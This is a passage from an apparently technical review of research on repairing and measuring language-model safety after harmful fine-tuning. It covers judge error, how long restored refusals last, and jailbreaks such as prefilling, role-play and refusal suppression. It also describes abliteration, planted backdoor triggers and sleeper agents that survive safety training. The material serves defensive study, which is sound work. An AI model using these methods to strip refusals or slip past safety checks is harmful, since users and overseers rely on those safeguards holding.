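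This probably explains much of the apparent damage in the models with the best ARC scores. The share of harmful answers rose from 27.0% to 48.7% for Qwen3 4B and from 6.8% to 35.8% for Qwen3 8B. For Llama 1B, the smallest model in the study, it rose only from 9.4% to 10.7%. Model family and task can therefore affect whether a model's answers break down more than size does.

Agreement between Llama Guard and the SORRY-Bench evaluator, which checks whether a model complied with the request, rose with model size. The team compared the two judges on models trained on Alpaca, where single-letter answers are unlikely. For Llama 1B, the judges' scores often moved in opposite directions. From the first epoch to the fifth, its answers became less harmful according to Llama Guard but more compliant according to SORRY-Bench. The team suspects that small models write less coherent answers, which are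 harder to judge.

An invented example shows how much this could distort a comparison. A small and a large model both give unsafe answers to 2% of harmful requests, and the judge catches 90% of these. It also wrongly flags 1% of the large model's safe answers and 10% of the small model's, which are less coherent. The measured rates are

large model: 0.02 × 0.90 + 0.98 × 0.01 = 2.8%

small model: 0.02 × 0.90 + 0.98 × 0.10 = 11.6%

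The small model would appear to be four times as unsafe. If its measured rate before the damage was 3%, it would seem never to recover, no matter how many safety examples the provider used.

*STAR-1*, *Think Before Refusal* and the Egida study all used a version of Llama Guard as their main safety judge. If Llama Guard misclassifies incoherent answers the same way in all three, their results aren't fully independent evidence that larger models end up safer. The problem is probably worst for the smallest models, such as Gemma 2 2B, which had the highest rate of compliance with harmful requests in *Think Before Refusal*, and should matter less for the 7B and 8B models in the Egida study.

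Human raters are also an imperfect standard. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues had five people label answers from ten models. When the answers that people were unsure about were left out, Llama Guard agreed with the raters 77.7% of the time, slightly more than they agreed with one another (75.5%). A difference of two or three points between a small and a large model is therefore weak evidence, even when the test set is large.

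### How to measure the effect of size

A direct test would use one family of models with similar safety training at every size, such as 1, 8 and 70 billion parameters. Researchers would damage each model until refusals were equally improbable, measured by the average of −log p(refusal | harmful request). Unlike the attack success rate, this average keeps rising as the damage worsens. The damage would have to be severe enough that one safety example could not restore safety at any size, since otherwise the comparison would be limited by the same one-example minimum as the Llama 2 experiment.

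Researchers would then repair each model with 1, 3, 10, 30, 100 and 300 safety examples, using the same number of updates each time and a learning rate tuned for each model size. They would need several different sets of examples for each amount, because some refusals repair a model much better than others. With three model sizes, six amounts and five sets per amount, this makes 90 repairs. They would also test each repaired model for over-refusal and check that its answers are coherent.

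The repairs would take fairly little time, and most of the work would be testing. In the Egida study, 270 training runs took about 45 hours in total, while the safety tests took 1,029 hours.

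## Whether restored safety survives further fine-tuning

Customers often fine-tune the same model more than once, so restoring safety with a small amount of data is much less useful if the next round of training undoes it. Few experiments test whether the restored safety lasts. They cover models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, and several used models that had never lost their safety.

### Measuring durability

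Durability means how well a model's refusals withstand a fixed dose of new fine-tuning. The dose includes the training examples, the training method, the learning rate and the number of updates. To compare a restored model with its original, researchers can give both the same dose and subtract the resulting attack success rates (ASRs):

durability gap = ASR of the restored model after the dose − ASR of the original model after the dose

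A positive durability gap means the restored model's safety is less durable than the original's. Suppose both models answer 4% of harmful requests at first. After fine-tuning on another 100 harmless examples, the original answers 20% and the restored model answers 50%. The durability gap is 30 points, even though the recovered share was 1.

The further fine-tuning has to be moderate. If it is strong enough to make both models answer 95% of harmful requests, the gap between them will be near zero even if one model stopped refusing much sooner than the other.

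### A repaired model next to its original

An appendix to *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) comes closest to this test. The team started with a version of Llama 3 8B whose refusals had been removed by abliteration, which finds the refusal direction and edits it out of the weights. They repaired the model using probes, small classifiers that predict from its hidden states whether an answer is harmful. They trained the model towards answers the probes classed as harmless and kept updating the probes so that the model couldn't just learn to evade them.

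On 40 harmful requests, the most successful version of this repair lowered the average harmfulness score from 0.76 to 0.05, on a scale from 0 to 1. The original model scored 0.09, which gives a recovered share of 1.06. The team then trained both models on 400 conversations with LoRA for 75 updates, varying how many were harmful. The starting scores in the table differ slightly from those above because the team used a newer version of the judge.

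| Harmful share of the 400 conversations | Original | Restored |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 0.11 | 0.09 |
| 0% | 0.12 | 0.83 |
| 20% | 0.86 | 0.66 |
| 40% | 0.83 | 0.70 |
| 60% | 0.84 | 0.72 |
| 80% | 0.83 | 0.76 |
| 100% | 0.82 | 0.75 |

Fine-tuning on harmless conversations barely affected the original model's safety but wiped out the restored model's. The three other repaired versions tested also lost theirs. When the data also included harmful conversations, both models became unsafe, though the restored one was slightly less harmful. Which model is more durable therefore depends on how much harmful data the fine-tuning includes.

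This repair was unusual because it included no example refusals, and the restored model rarely refuses. When asked for a tutorial on making a bomb, it gave a recipe for a "bomb dish" with chicken and peppers. The team suggests, but did not test, that the repair was a small update to the abliterated weights and that further training overrode it. A repair with a handful of refusals is also a small update to damaged weights, so it could have the same weakness. But it may reactivate refusals that the model learned earlier, whereas this repair taught a new way of avoiding harm.

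The restored model withstood a second abliteration, which raised its score only from 0.13 to 0.17. The same attack raised the original model's score from 0.09 to 0.76. The restored model probably held up better because abliteration removes refusals, and it hardly depended on them.

### Five rounds of damage and repair

In *The Art of (Mis)alignment*, Zhang and colleagues damaged and repaired the safety of Llama 3.1 8B five times in a row, using ORPO for both steps. Each attack used the same 390 harmful questions, with the harmful answers marked as preferred, and each repair used the same 950 examples from safe-rlhf.

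Comparing the first attack, on the original model, with the second, on a restored one, gives a rough test of durability. The share of unsafe answers after each attack tended to fall from round to round, which suggests that the restored model was, if anything, slightly harder to damage. But the share after each repair tended to rise, so the repairs became less complete.

The simplest explanation is that the model became harder to change in either direction. Each round trained a new set of added weights and merged it into the model, so after one attack and one repair the weights are

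θ_restored = θ₀ + A_attack + A_repair

Repairing an attacked model restores its original weights only if the weight changes from the attack and the repair cancel exactly. They didn't cancel even when Zhang and colleagues repaired the model with the same questions used in the attack and swapped the preferred and rejected answers. Over repeated rounds of attack and repair, the effects of earlier rounds accumulated, and the scores after attack and after repair moved closer together.

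Resistance to further fine-tuning can also keep a model unsafe. When hh-rlhf was the repair data, the first repair was weak. In later rounds the share of unsafe answers settled at about 77%, and neither the attacks nor the repairs changed it much. Usefulness declined modestly over the five rounds with each of the three repair sets.

All of these results come from one model and one training method. The attacks also reused the same questions, so the restored model had already seen them all. A customer's second fine-tuning run would normally use new data, which might do more damage than repeating the old attack.

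### An immunity that came from answer length

Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, ran similar cycles with emergent misalignment, the general bad behaviour that narrow training can cause. They trained Qwen2.5 14B on risky financial advice, then on sound advice, then on risky advice again. At regular intervals they asked it eight harmless questions, 50 times each, and counted the coherent answers that a judge scored as badly misaligned.

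Fine-tuning on risky advice sharply increased misaligned answers, and training on just 40 examples of sound advice reversed most of the increase. The model stayed aligned when the team fine-tuned it on risky advice again, so the brief training on sound advice appeared to have made it immune.

However, the sound answers, which GPT-4o had written, were much longer than the risky ones. The team repeated the experiment with new versions of about the same length. This time the second round of risky advice did misalign the model, and the repair lost most of its apparent speed. The team saw similar trends with medical advice.

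The paper doesn't establish how length produced the immunity. One possibility is that longer answers contain more training text, so the same number of examples gave the model more sound advice than risky advice. Such differences can be large. When 20% of the conversations in the probe experiment were harmful, harmful answers made up only 7% of the training text, because the harmless conversations were longer. Durability tests should therefore match the amount of text as well as the number of examples.

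Rao and colleagues measured bad answers to harmless questions, so these results don't show how long restored refusals last. They also tested the models on the harmful requests in StrongReject and found no strong sign of misalignment.

### A small amount of extra safety training

Repairing a model with a few refusals resembles giving an intact model some extra safety training, so how well the extra training lasts may suggest how well a repair would last. Guo and colleagues compared three versions each of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B: the released model, one trained on 256 extra safety examples, and one trained on about 10,000. None of the models had lost its safety beforehand. The table shows their ASRs after fine-tuning on Alpaca or on Dolly, a similar set of harmless instructions.

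| New fine-tuning | Llama, released | Llama, 256 extra | Llama, 10,000 extra | Qwen, released | Qwen, 256 extra | Qwen, 10,000 extra |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 7.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 100 Alpaca, all weights | 75.4 | 85.7 | 59.6 | 63.6 | 72.4 | 67.5 |
| 100 Dolly, all weights | 66.9 | 71.0 | 64.5 | 73.6 | 79.6 | 67.8 |
| 5,000 Alpaca, all weights | 71.2 | 74.8 | 67.6 | 57.9 | 69.4 | 57.6 |
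| 100 Alpaca, LoRA | 2.4 | 24.5 | 11.0 | 4.5 | 0.1 | 2.5 |
| 5,000 Alpaca, LoRA | 44.8 | 58.8 | 31.2 | 9.1 | 21.2 | 16.7 |

The versions with 256 extra safety examples looked safer at first, starting at 0%, but after further fine-tuning they were less safe than the released models in nine of the ten comparisons.

In nine of ten comparisons, the version with 10,000 extra examples ended up safer than the one with 256. For Llama, the 10,000-example version was also usually safer than the released model, but the results for Qwen were mixed. For instance, after all weights were trained on 100 Alpaca examples, Qwen's ASR was 67.5% with 10,000 extra examples and 63.6% with none.

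Gaps of a few points may be noise. In another experiment in the same paper, 100 random Alpaca examples gave the three Llama versions ASRs of 76.2%, 83.0% and 63.4%, up to four points away from the figures in the table. The ranking of the three versions also depends on the examples. When the team used an existing method to pick 100 Alpaca examples that conflicted as little as possible with safety, the ASRs were 66.7%, 61.8% and 70.6%, which made the version with the most safety training the least safe.

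Even where 10,000 extra safety examples helped, fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples removed most of the added safety. On StrongReject, the Llama model trained on the extra safety examples gave safe answers 90.5% of the time before this fine-tuning and 47.0% afterwards. The released model scored 44.8% without any fine-tuning. Preference training didn't solve the problem either. A Llama model trained for safety with DPO went from 0% unsafe answers to 67.0% after fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples.

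The version with 256 examples is closer to a small repair. At the paper's settings, its extra training took 65 updates, compared with about 2,500 for the larger set and 35 for Guo and colleagues' repair with fifty examples. It is therefore plausible that a restored model with an ASR of 0% is more fragile than an original model with an ASR of 6%. This remains a guess, because Guo and colleagues didn't fine-tune their repaired models again.

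### More safety data from the start

Perin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LoX*, varied the amount of safety data on a larger scale. They used DPO to train versions of the pre-trained Llama 2 7B on between 22,500 and 65,600 preference pairs from hh-rlhf, which brought the ASR on 100 AdvBench requests to 0% or 1%. They then fine-tuned each version on school mathematics. According to the main text, the ASR rose to 33% in the version trained on the least safety data and to 15% in the version trained on the most.

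The paper reports the first figure inconsistently. An appendix gives 53%, 32%, 36% and 15% for the four amounts of data, in increasing order, while another table gives 47% for the smallest amount and 11% for the largest. The direction of the effect is the same in both, but its size is uncertain.

Further tests with other fine-tuning data, and with Mistral 7B, make the overall results less consistent. The obedience data in the table consists of the ten examples used in the attack from Qi and colleagues.

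| Model | New fine-tuning | ASR with 22,500 safety pairs (%) | ASR with 65,600 safety pairs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | School mathematics | 47 | 11 |
| Llama 2 7B | Alpaca | 69 | 32 |
| Llama 2 7B | Obedience | 69.3 | 84.3 |
| Mistral 7B | School mathematics | 12 | 22 |
| Mistral 7B | Alpaca | 80 | 69 |
| Mistral 7B | Obedience | 48.3 | 36.6 |

More safety data led to a lower attack success rate (ASR) in four of the six cases. The obedience results are averages of three runs, which varied a great deal. Mistral with 65,600 pairs had ASRs of 68%, 0% and 42%, so its average is unreliable. Llama's runs were more consistent, and the extra safety data seems to have made the attack work better on that model.

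To explain why more data helped, Perin and colleagues looked at the weight change from safety training. They measured what share of the model's total weight change since pre-training lay in the ten strongest directions of that safety update. In the version with 22,500 pairs, fine-tuning on mathematics cut this share from 0.43 to 0.17, which is 39% of its earlier value. In the version with 65,600 pairs, the share fell from 0.39 to 0.22, which is 56% of its earlier value.

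They conclude that fine-tuning weakens safety by counteracting these directions. But any large update in other directions would also reduce the share, even if it didn't change the safety directions. More data also meant more training, about 1,540 steps compared with 530. A larger safety update would be harder to dilute, so the benefit could come from the extra steps as much as from the extra examples.

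### The elasticity argument

In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) reach the opposite conclusion, that more safety training makes a model lose its safety faster. They argue that language models are elastic, meaning they tend to return to their pre-training behaviour when further training disturbs them.

They treat a language model as a text compressor. A model that gives the next word probability p can store that word in about −log₂ p bits, so a word with probability 1/2 takes one bit and a word with probability 1/8 takes three. Training that makes text more probable therefore reduces the number of bits needed to store it. A model of limited size can't store everything perfectly, so it compresses best overall by favouring the larger datasets.

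Suppose the pre-training data is k times as large as the safety data, and someone adds a little new data. Ji and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the model's fit to the safety data then changes about k times as fast as its fit to the pre-training data. They compare this to two springs joined end to end:

force ∝ (size of dataset) × (change in the model's fit to that dataset)

In this analogy, each dataset is a spring, and larger datasets are stiffer springs. If two springs with stiffnesses of 99 and 1 are joined end to end, stretching the pair by 10 cm stretches the stiff one by 0.1 cm and the weak one by 9.9 cm. The safety data is the weak spring because there is much less of it.

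Read literally, this formula supports Perin and colleagues. Doubling the safety data would double the stiffness of the weak spring, so the same force would stretch it half as far. The prediction that more safety training makes safety fall faster comes from a different part of the analogy, in which a model pulled further from its pre-training behaviour snaps back harder. The theorem doesn't establish which effect is stronger.

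The theorem also treats the model as if it had trained on all the datasets together, each weighted in proportion to its size. In practice, developers do safety training after pre-training, and a customer's fine-tuning comes after that, with its own learning rate and number of epochs. The main theoretical limitation given in the paper is a different assumption, about how the data is distributed.

*Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) later applied the idea to individual training examples. It proposes that examples with large gradients, where the safety-trained model's predictions are furthest from the desired answers, may do the most to return the model to its behavior before safety training. If so, a provider could make a customer's fine-tuning safer by leaving those examples out.

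### Rebound and model size

Ji and colleagues tested Llama 2 7B and a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model for rebound, their term for a model's return towards its pre-training behaviour when it is fine-tuned further. They first trained each model on 1,000 to 10,000 question-and-answer pairs that BeaverTails labels as safe, then on 100 to 2,000 that it labels as unsafe. Models trained on more safe data were safer before the unsafe training, but their safety scores then fell faster and ended lower. The decline later slowed, which the team attributes to the models having nearly returned to their pre-training behaviour.

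The models trained on more safe data ended up with lower safety scores than those trained on less, which is better evidence for rebound than a faster fall alone would be. A model that starts higher has further to fall. If one model drops from a safety score of 90 to 40 and another from 70 to 40, the first has lost more but both are equally unsafe.

Models trained to write positive film reviews and then negative ones showed the same pattern, so it isn't specific to safety. The pattern may come partly from the format of the data. Ten thousand safe answers to BeaverTails questions also teach a model how to answer BeaverTails questions, so training on unsafe examples then only has to change what the answers say. A customer's data would rarely match the safety data this closely.

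Rebound also seemed to grow with model size. Among Qwen models with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters, the larger models' scores fell faster at first and more slowly later. A similar trend appeared with more pre-training data, in versions of TinyLlama trained on 2, 2.5 and 3 trillion tokens.

If this held for restored models, larger models might recover from fewer safety examples but lose the restored refusals sooner. But results from three model sizes up to 7 billion parameters are weak evidence for what happens at 70 billion, and the same learning rate can change a larger model more. Ji and colleagues leave to future work whether elasticity increases with the number of parameters.

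### Whether the results conflict

Perin and colleagues and Ji and colleagues used different methods to test whether more safety data makes refusals more durable, which may be why their results seem to conflict. Perin and colleagues trained on tens of thousands of preference pairs, then fine-tuned mostly on harmless data, and counted only fully harmful answers. Ji and colleagues trained on at most 10,000 safe answers, then on unsafe ones, and averaged a safety score over all answers.

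The type of new fine-tuning probably matters most. In the probe experiment, switching from harmless to partly harmful data reversed the order of the original and restored models. In *LoX*, more safety data protected Llama 2 against fine-tuning on mathematics and Alpaca but not against fine-tuning on the obedience examples, which directly oppose refusal. Both findings are compatible with the idea that safety training can protect a model from incidental damage without protecting it from training that targets its refusals. But Mistral's results don't follow this pattern, and no experiment has varied the amount of safety data and the type of attack together on enough models to test it.

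The safety data also differs in quality, since many BeaverTails entries labelled safe aren't refusals. Some of Ji's models may have learned to answer harmful questions cautiously instead of declining them, and that behaviour could be easier to undo.

The experiments by Guo and Perin are more relevant to a provider whose customers have ordinary data. They suggest that a large amount of safety training often survives further fine-tuning better than a small amount. This is a problem for repairs that use little safety data, because the number of examples that restores refusal today may be too small to keep it through the next round of fine-tuning. Ji's results are more relevant to someone who expects deliberate attacks, where more safety data may not help.

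### Extending the safety update

A provider might be able to make refusals more durable without collecting more data. The method that gives *LoX* its name takes the weight change from safety training and extends it in its strongest directions:

W_new = W_base + ΔW + α · P_k ΔW

W_base is a weight matrix before safety training, ΔW is the change from safety training, and P_k keeps only the part of that change in its k strongest directions. For the Llama 2 model trained on 65,600 safety pairs, Perin and colleagues used six directions and α = 1.25, so the weights moved 2.25 times as far in those directions as they had in safety training.

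After this change, fine-tuning on Dolly raised the ASR to 7% instead of 52%, and fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples raised it to 9% instead of 63%. Accuracy on school mathematics after fine-tuning was 36.5%, compared with 37.1% without the change. The team's explanation is that the original model is in such a narrow safe region of the space of possible weights that a small change to the weights moves it out, while the extended model is in a wider one.

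The protection disappeared when the team fine-tuned on mathematics with a higher learning rate. The obedience attack also worked better after the change in the Llama model with only 22,500 safety pairs (81.3% compared with 69.3%). Even before any fine-tuning, the extended model was less helpful, scoring 1.79 out of 5 compared with 2.08, and it answered some harmful requests with only "No".

Perin and colleagues applied the method only to models with intact safety training. A provider could try the formula on a repaired model, with the damaged weights as W_base and the change made by the repair as ΔW. Repairing a model with one or two refusals can already leave it stricter than it was originally, so extending the repair further could easily increase over-refusal. The provider would need to test for that before releasing the model.

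## Whether restored safety holds against adversarial prompts and hidden triggers

Researchers tested most of the repairs above on plain harmful requests, such as a direct question about making a bomb. An attacker may instead disguise the request, or may have planted a hidden trigger in the training data. A low attack success rate (ASR) on plain requests is weak evidence of protection against either. The experiments on attacks and triggers cover models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, but only a few of these experiments tested a model that had been damaged and then repaired.

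### Damage that plain requests miss

Guan, Chen and Pan (2026), in *When Do Model Internals Help?*, used LoRA to fine-tune three safety-trained models on 20,000 harmless Alpaca examples. They tested each model on about 310 harmful requests, first as written and then with two well-known attacks. Refusal suppression adds an instruction to avoid the usual wording of a refusal, and the role-play attack adds an instruction to speak as an amoral character. The table shows attack success rates (ASRs) before and after fine-tuning.

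| Model | Plain requests (%) | Refusal suppression (%) | Role play (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 6.1 → 20.4 | 34.9 → 51.9 | 83.3 → 84.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.9 → 1.0 | 29.7 → 35.8 | 16.6 → 39.3 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.3 → 1.3 | 21.7 → 30.4 | 23.3 → 96.2 |

The two larger models look undamaged on plain requests, but under the role-play attack, the 14B model went from resisting most requests to answering nearly all of them. A provider who tested only plain requests would miss this damage. A repair could also return the attack success rate (ASR) on plain requests to its original level while leaving the model vulnerable to the role-play attack.

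### Refusal in the first few words

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token depends on the ones before it. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2025) calls safety shallow if safety training mainly changed the first few tokens of the model's answers.

In the extreme case, training lowers the probability of the first token of a harmful answer to zero and changes nothing else. If h is the harmful answer to a request x, then

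π(h | x) = π(h₁ | x) · π(rest of h | x, h₁) = 0 · 1 = 0

The model never gives this answer on its own, but it completes the answer every time if someone supplies the first token. This attack, known as prefilling, is practical because some interfaces let users write the start of the model's answer.

Real models come close to this case. Llama 2 7B began 96.1% of its answers to HEx-PHI requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". When Qi and colleagues supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, the ASR was 42.1%, and with 40 tokens it was 57.0%. They also compared the safety-trained model with its pre-trained version at each position in harmful answers, and found that the two differed a great deal over the first few tokens and much less after that.

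Making a model start its answers with a refusal phrase reduces harmful answers, even if the model has had no safety training. The pre-trained Llama 2 7B gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests. This fell to 14.4% when its answers had to start with "I apologize", and to 2.1% with "I apologize, but I cannot". Guo and colleagues' experiment with "I'm sorry" lacked this control.

Ordinary safety training rarely teaches a model to stop partway through a harmful answer. The example answers people write don't begin with harmful instructions and then switch to a refusal. In reinforcement learning, a model that consistently opens with a refusal almost never produces a harmful opening, so it is rarely penalized for continuing one.

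Most small repairs don't teach a model to stop partway through a harmful answer. The one-example repair, for instance, trains only a refusal that starts at the first token. It might still return a model to its original condition, because harmful fine-tuning also changes the model's predictions most for the first few tokens. If its predictions for later tokens hardly changed, they need little repair. Even then, the model would regain only its original protection, which was weak.

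### Training on bad starts

Qi and colleagues deepened the safety of Llama 2 7B with 256 recovery examples. Each consists of a harmful request x, a harmful answer h and a refusal r. Training shows the model the request and the first k tokens of the harmful answer, then teaches it to continue with the refusal:

L = 0.2 · E[ −log π(r | x, first k tokens of h) ] + 0.8 · E[ −log π(y | x′) ]

Half of the time k is zero, which gives an ordinary safety example. Otherwise k is a random number from 1 to 100. The second term trains the model on its own earlier answers y to harmless Alpaca instructions x′, to keep it from changing in other ways.

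| Attack | ASR before (%) | ASR after (%) |
|---|---|---|
| First 5 tokens of a harmful answer supplied | 42.1 | 2.8 |
| First 40 tokens supplied | 57.0 | 4.5 |
| Optimised text added to HEx-PHI requests | 36.5 | 18.4 |
| Optimised text added to AdvBench requests | 65.6 | 19.0 |
| Varied sampling settings, HEx-PHI | 54.9 | 11.3 |

Prefilling, the attack that the training examples imitate, became much less effective. Attacks using text that a search algorithm had optimised by trial and error still worked nearly a fifth of the time, and harmful fine-tuning could still remove the model's safety. The model's score on a general helpfulness test fell slightly, from 51.8 to 49.5.

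This is a small amount of data for such a large effect, but the model's safety was still intact when training began. A provider could try using the same examples to repair a model whose safety has been damaged. Each example needs a harmful answer as well as a refusal, so it is slightly harder to produce than an ordinary safety example.

### A restored model under attack

In *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) damaged the safety of three models with one epoch of LoRA training on the harmless Dolly instructions. They then restored it and tested whether it held under a prefilling attack.

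Their repair needs the original model and its pre-trained version, as well as the damaged one. It first trains the damaged model for three epochs to match the original's predictions on mathematics problems. It then trains for 15 more epochs on 330 harmful question-and-answer pairs and 5,000 mathematics problems. In this second stage the model imitates a teacher that exaggerates the effect of safety training:

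teacher's score for a token = 1.2 · (original's score) − 0.2 · (pre-trained model's score)

The teacher raises a token's score if the original model scores it higher than the pre-trained model does, and lowers it if the original scores it lower. For example, a token scored 5 by the original and 3 by the pre-trained model gets 5.4 from the teacher, while one scored 2 and 4 gets 1.6. At each position in a harmful answer, the method also finds the 100 tokens that the pre-trained model scores highest relative to the original, and penalises large scores for them. Most of these tokens were punctuation, formatting and common words rather than harmful ones.

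The table shows the percentage of harmful answers to plain AdvBench requests.

| Model | Original | Damaged | Restored | Recovered share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.4 | 25.5 | 1.0 | 1.02 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.0 | 24.7 | 0.5 | 0.98 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.0 | 21.4 | 0.3 | 0.99 |

Under the prefilling attack, the restored model's attack success rate (ASR) was 44.5%, compared with 47.4% for the undamaged original. With three other methods, Vaccine, SaLoRA and Safe LoRA, the ASR was between 69.3% and 73.4%. Bach and colleagues don't name the model they tested, but they probably used Llama 3.1 8B and supplied only the first four tokens of the response, because elsewhere they report an ASR of 47.5% for that set-up, close to the original's 47.4%.

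Testing only with plain requests may miss most of the difference between methods. SaLoRA's version of Llama 3.1 gave harmful answers to 8.1% of plain requests, about 7 percentage points more than the restored model. The gap was about 25 points under attack.

The repair therefore restored roughly the original model's resistance, but the original model failed almost half of the time. With longer openings, attacks on the undamaged Llama 3.1 8B succeeded 90.1% of the time. Applying the method to the undamaged model lowered this to 14.8%. The restored model had a higher attack success rate than that, even under what was probably a weaker attack, so damage may make safety harder to deepen. The team didn't test for over-refusal or compare its method with retraining on a few refusals.

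### From 100 pairs to 63,000

Guan and colleagues also measured how resistance to refusal suppression grows with the amount of safety data. They trained the intact Qwen2.5 1.5B with DPO on different numbers of preference pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, using either all pairs or only those with one safe and one unsafe answer. The update counts in the table follow from their batch size of 256 and two epochs of training.

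| Preference pairs | Updates (approximate) | ASR, all data (%) | ASR, filtered data (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 34.9 | 34.9 |
| 100 | 2 | 34.6 | 33.9 |
| 1,000 | 8 | 31.4 | 24.0 |
| 2,000 | 16 | 26.3 | 12.8 |
| 5,000 (filtered: 5,406) | 40 | 25.0 | 0.3 |
| 20,000 | 160 | 16.3 | – |
| 63,094 | 490 | 9.9 | – |

Training on a hundred pairs had almost no effect, perhaps partly because the model received only two updates, whereas the one-example repair uses ten. Guan and colleagues note that their larger datasets also meant more training, so the table can't separate the effect of more data from the effect of more training.

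Data quality mattered at least as much. After about 40 updates, training on the filtered pairs reduced the ASR to 0.3%, while training on the unfiltered pairs reduced it only to 25.0%. As in the DPO repairs described earlier, some preferred answers in the unfiltered data may be unsafe.

However, the smallest model, with its 0.3% ASR, also refused 69.2% of the harmless XSTest prompts after training on the filtered pairs, up from 47.6%. The same pairs worked much better on Llama 3.1 8B, where the ASR under refusal suppression fell from 29.7% to 0.0% and over-refusal fell from 10.8% to 8.8%. For Qwen2.5 14B, the ASR fell from 21.7% to 4.8% and over-refusal rose from 3.2% to 5.2%. The larger models may distinguish harmful from harmless requests better, but the 1.5B model already refused nearly half of the harmless prompts before this training.

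With 200 filtered pairs, steering the model's hidden states worked better than DPO. A small network trained to move hidden states from unsafe answers towards safe ones lowered the ASR to 27.4%, compared with 33.5% for DPO. Training the network on all 5,406 pairs lowered the ASR only to 25.6%, and the model's MMLU score fell from 57.6 to 43.2.

As in the Egida study, these models started with their safety training undamaged, so a model with damaged safety training might need less data to recover. But the original Qwen2.5 1.5B already answered more than a third of the requests under this attack, and a repair that only reactivates its old refusals can't make it safer than that. Making a model more resistant than it originally was requires teaching it something new, which took thousands of training pairs here.

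A provider with little safety data could screen the answers instead. Guan and colleagues tested this on a version of Qwen2.5 14B with extra DPO training. Fine-tuning on Alpaca had raised its average ASR under the two attacks from 5.8% to 50.0%. They ran its finished answers through a 32-billion-parameter model, used a small classifier on that model's hidden states to detect harmful answers, and replaced those with refusals. This lowered the ASR to 4.2%, a recovered share of 1.04, and raised over-refusal only from 10.8% to 12.4%. However, the attacks weren't designed to evade the classifier, and the method, like HyperSafe, leaves the damaged weights unchanged.

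### Hidden triggers

A backdoor makes a model misbehave when its prompt contains a particular trigger, such as an unusual phrase, and behave normally otherwise. An attacker can plant one by adding examples to the training data. Tests without the trigger will usually miss it, however many requests they include.

The one-example repair did surprisingly well against a simple backdoor. In *Safety at One Shot*, Zhang and colleagues planted the backdoor by fine-tuning on 200 harmful requests, half of which contained the trigger and came with harmful answers. The table shows attack success rates (ASRs) before and after the repair.

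| Model | Original (%) | Without trigger (%) | With trigger (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.5 | 12.4 → 0.0 | 92.7 → 0.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 23.6 | 45.5 → 15.5 | 82.4 → 18.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 12.1 | 58.2 → 9.1 | 92.7 → 10.6 |

The safety example didn't contain the trigger, so the models must have generalised from an ordinary refusal to requests with the trigger. This was probably easier because the backdoors were imprecise. Qwen2.5 answered more than half of the harmful requests even without the trigger, so a large part of the damage was a general loss of refusal.

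This kind of backdoor also seems to work mainly through the first few tokens. Qi and colleagues planted a similar one while using a loss that holds those tokens close to the original model:

L = −Σₜ (2/βₜ) · log σ( βₜ · log[ π(yₜ) / π_original(yₜ) ] )

Here π(yₜ) is the probability of token t given everything before it. A large βₜ sharply reduces a token's gradient once the token has become more probable than it was originally. They set β to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest. When a token is ten times as probable as it was originally, its gradient is 2% of the ordinary gradient if β is 2, and 89% if β is 0.1.

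With this loss, the ASR with the trigger was 10.9% for Llama 2 7B and 1.9% for a 7B Gemma model, compared with 90.9% and 82.3% after ordinary fine-tuning. The method requires control of the training run, so it prevents backdoors rather than repairing them. But the result suggests why one refusal could be enough, since training on a refusal changes the model's behavior on the same early tokens that the backdoor affected.

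### Backdoors that survive safety training

Earlier work found backdoors much harder to remove. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to have hidden malicious behaviours. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that these behaviours survived supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, which trains a model on prompts designed to expose bad behaviour. In some cases, adversarial training taught the models to recognise their triggers more accurately, so they looked safe in tests but still misbehaved when the real trigger appeared. Hubinger and colleagues found the backdoors most persistent in their largest models.

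Both results can be right, because the backdoors did different things. Zhang's trigger switched off the model's existing refusals, and the repair trained refusals, so it directly opposed the backdoor. When a trigger makes a model write malicious code, the request itself may be harmless, so the problem isn't a failure to refuse. Safety training without the trigger raises p(safe answer | request), while the backdoor affects p(answer | request and trigger). The loss doesn't contain the second probability, so the backdoor disappears only if the model generalises from prompts without the trigger to prompts with it.

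The amount and type of backdoor training may matter too. Li and colleagues' *TRACE* experiments showed that one safety example can fail to restore safety after heavier harmful fine-tuning, even without a trigger. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) planted backdoors in Pythia 6.9B that made it switch from English to German. They mixed in the poisoned examples on three different schedules. All three backdoors worked almost perfectly at first, but further training on clean data weakened them at different rates, so a backdoor's initial success rate doesn't reliably predict how long it will last.

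Souly and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to comply with harmful requests only when the trigger was present. The model kept refusing when the trigger was missing or replaced by a similar phrase. Testing the one-example repair on this more precise backdoor would show how much Zhang's result depended on using imprecise backdoors.

Model size also differs, since Zhang's trigger tests covered only models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. Souly and colleagues pre-trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters and found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor at every size, although the largest model saw more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. This backdoor made the model write gibberish, and the experiment measured how easily it could be planted rather than removed. If Hubinger's finding holds more widely, a larger model might need fewer examples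 to regain ordinary refusals but more to lose a backdoor.

### Removing a backdoor without losing refusal

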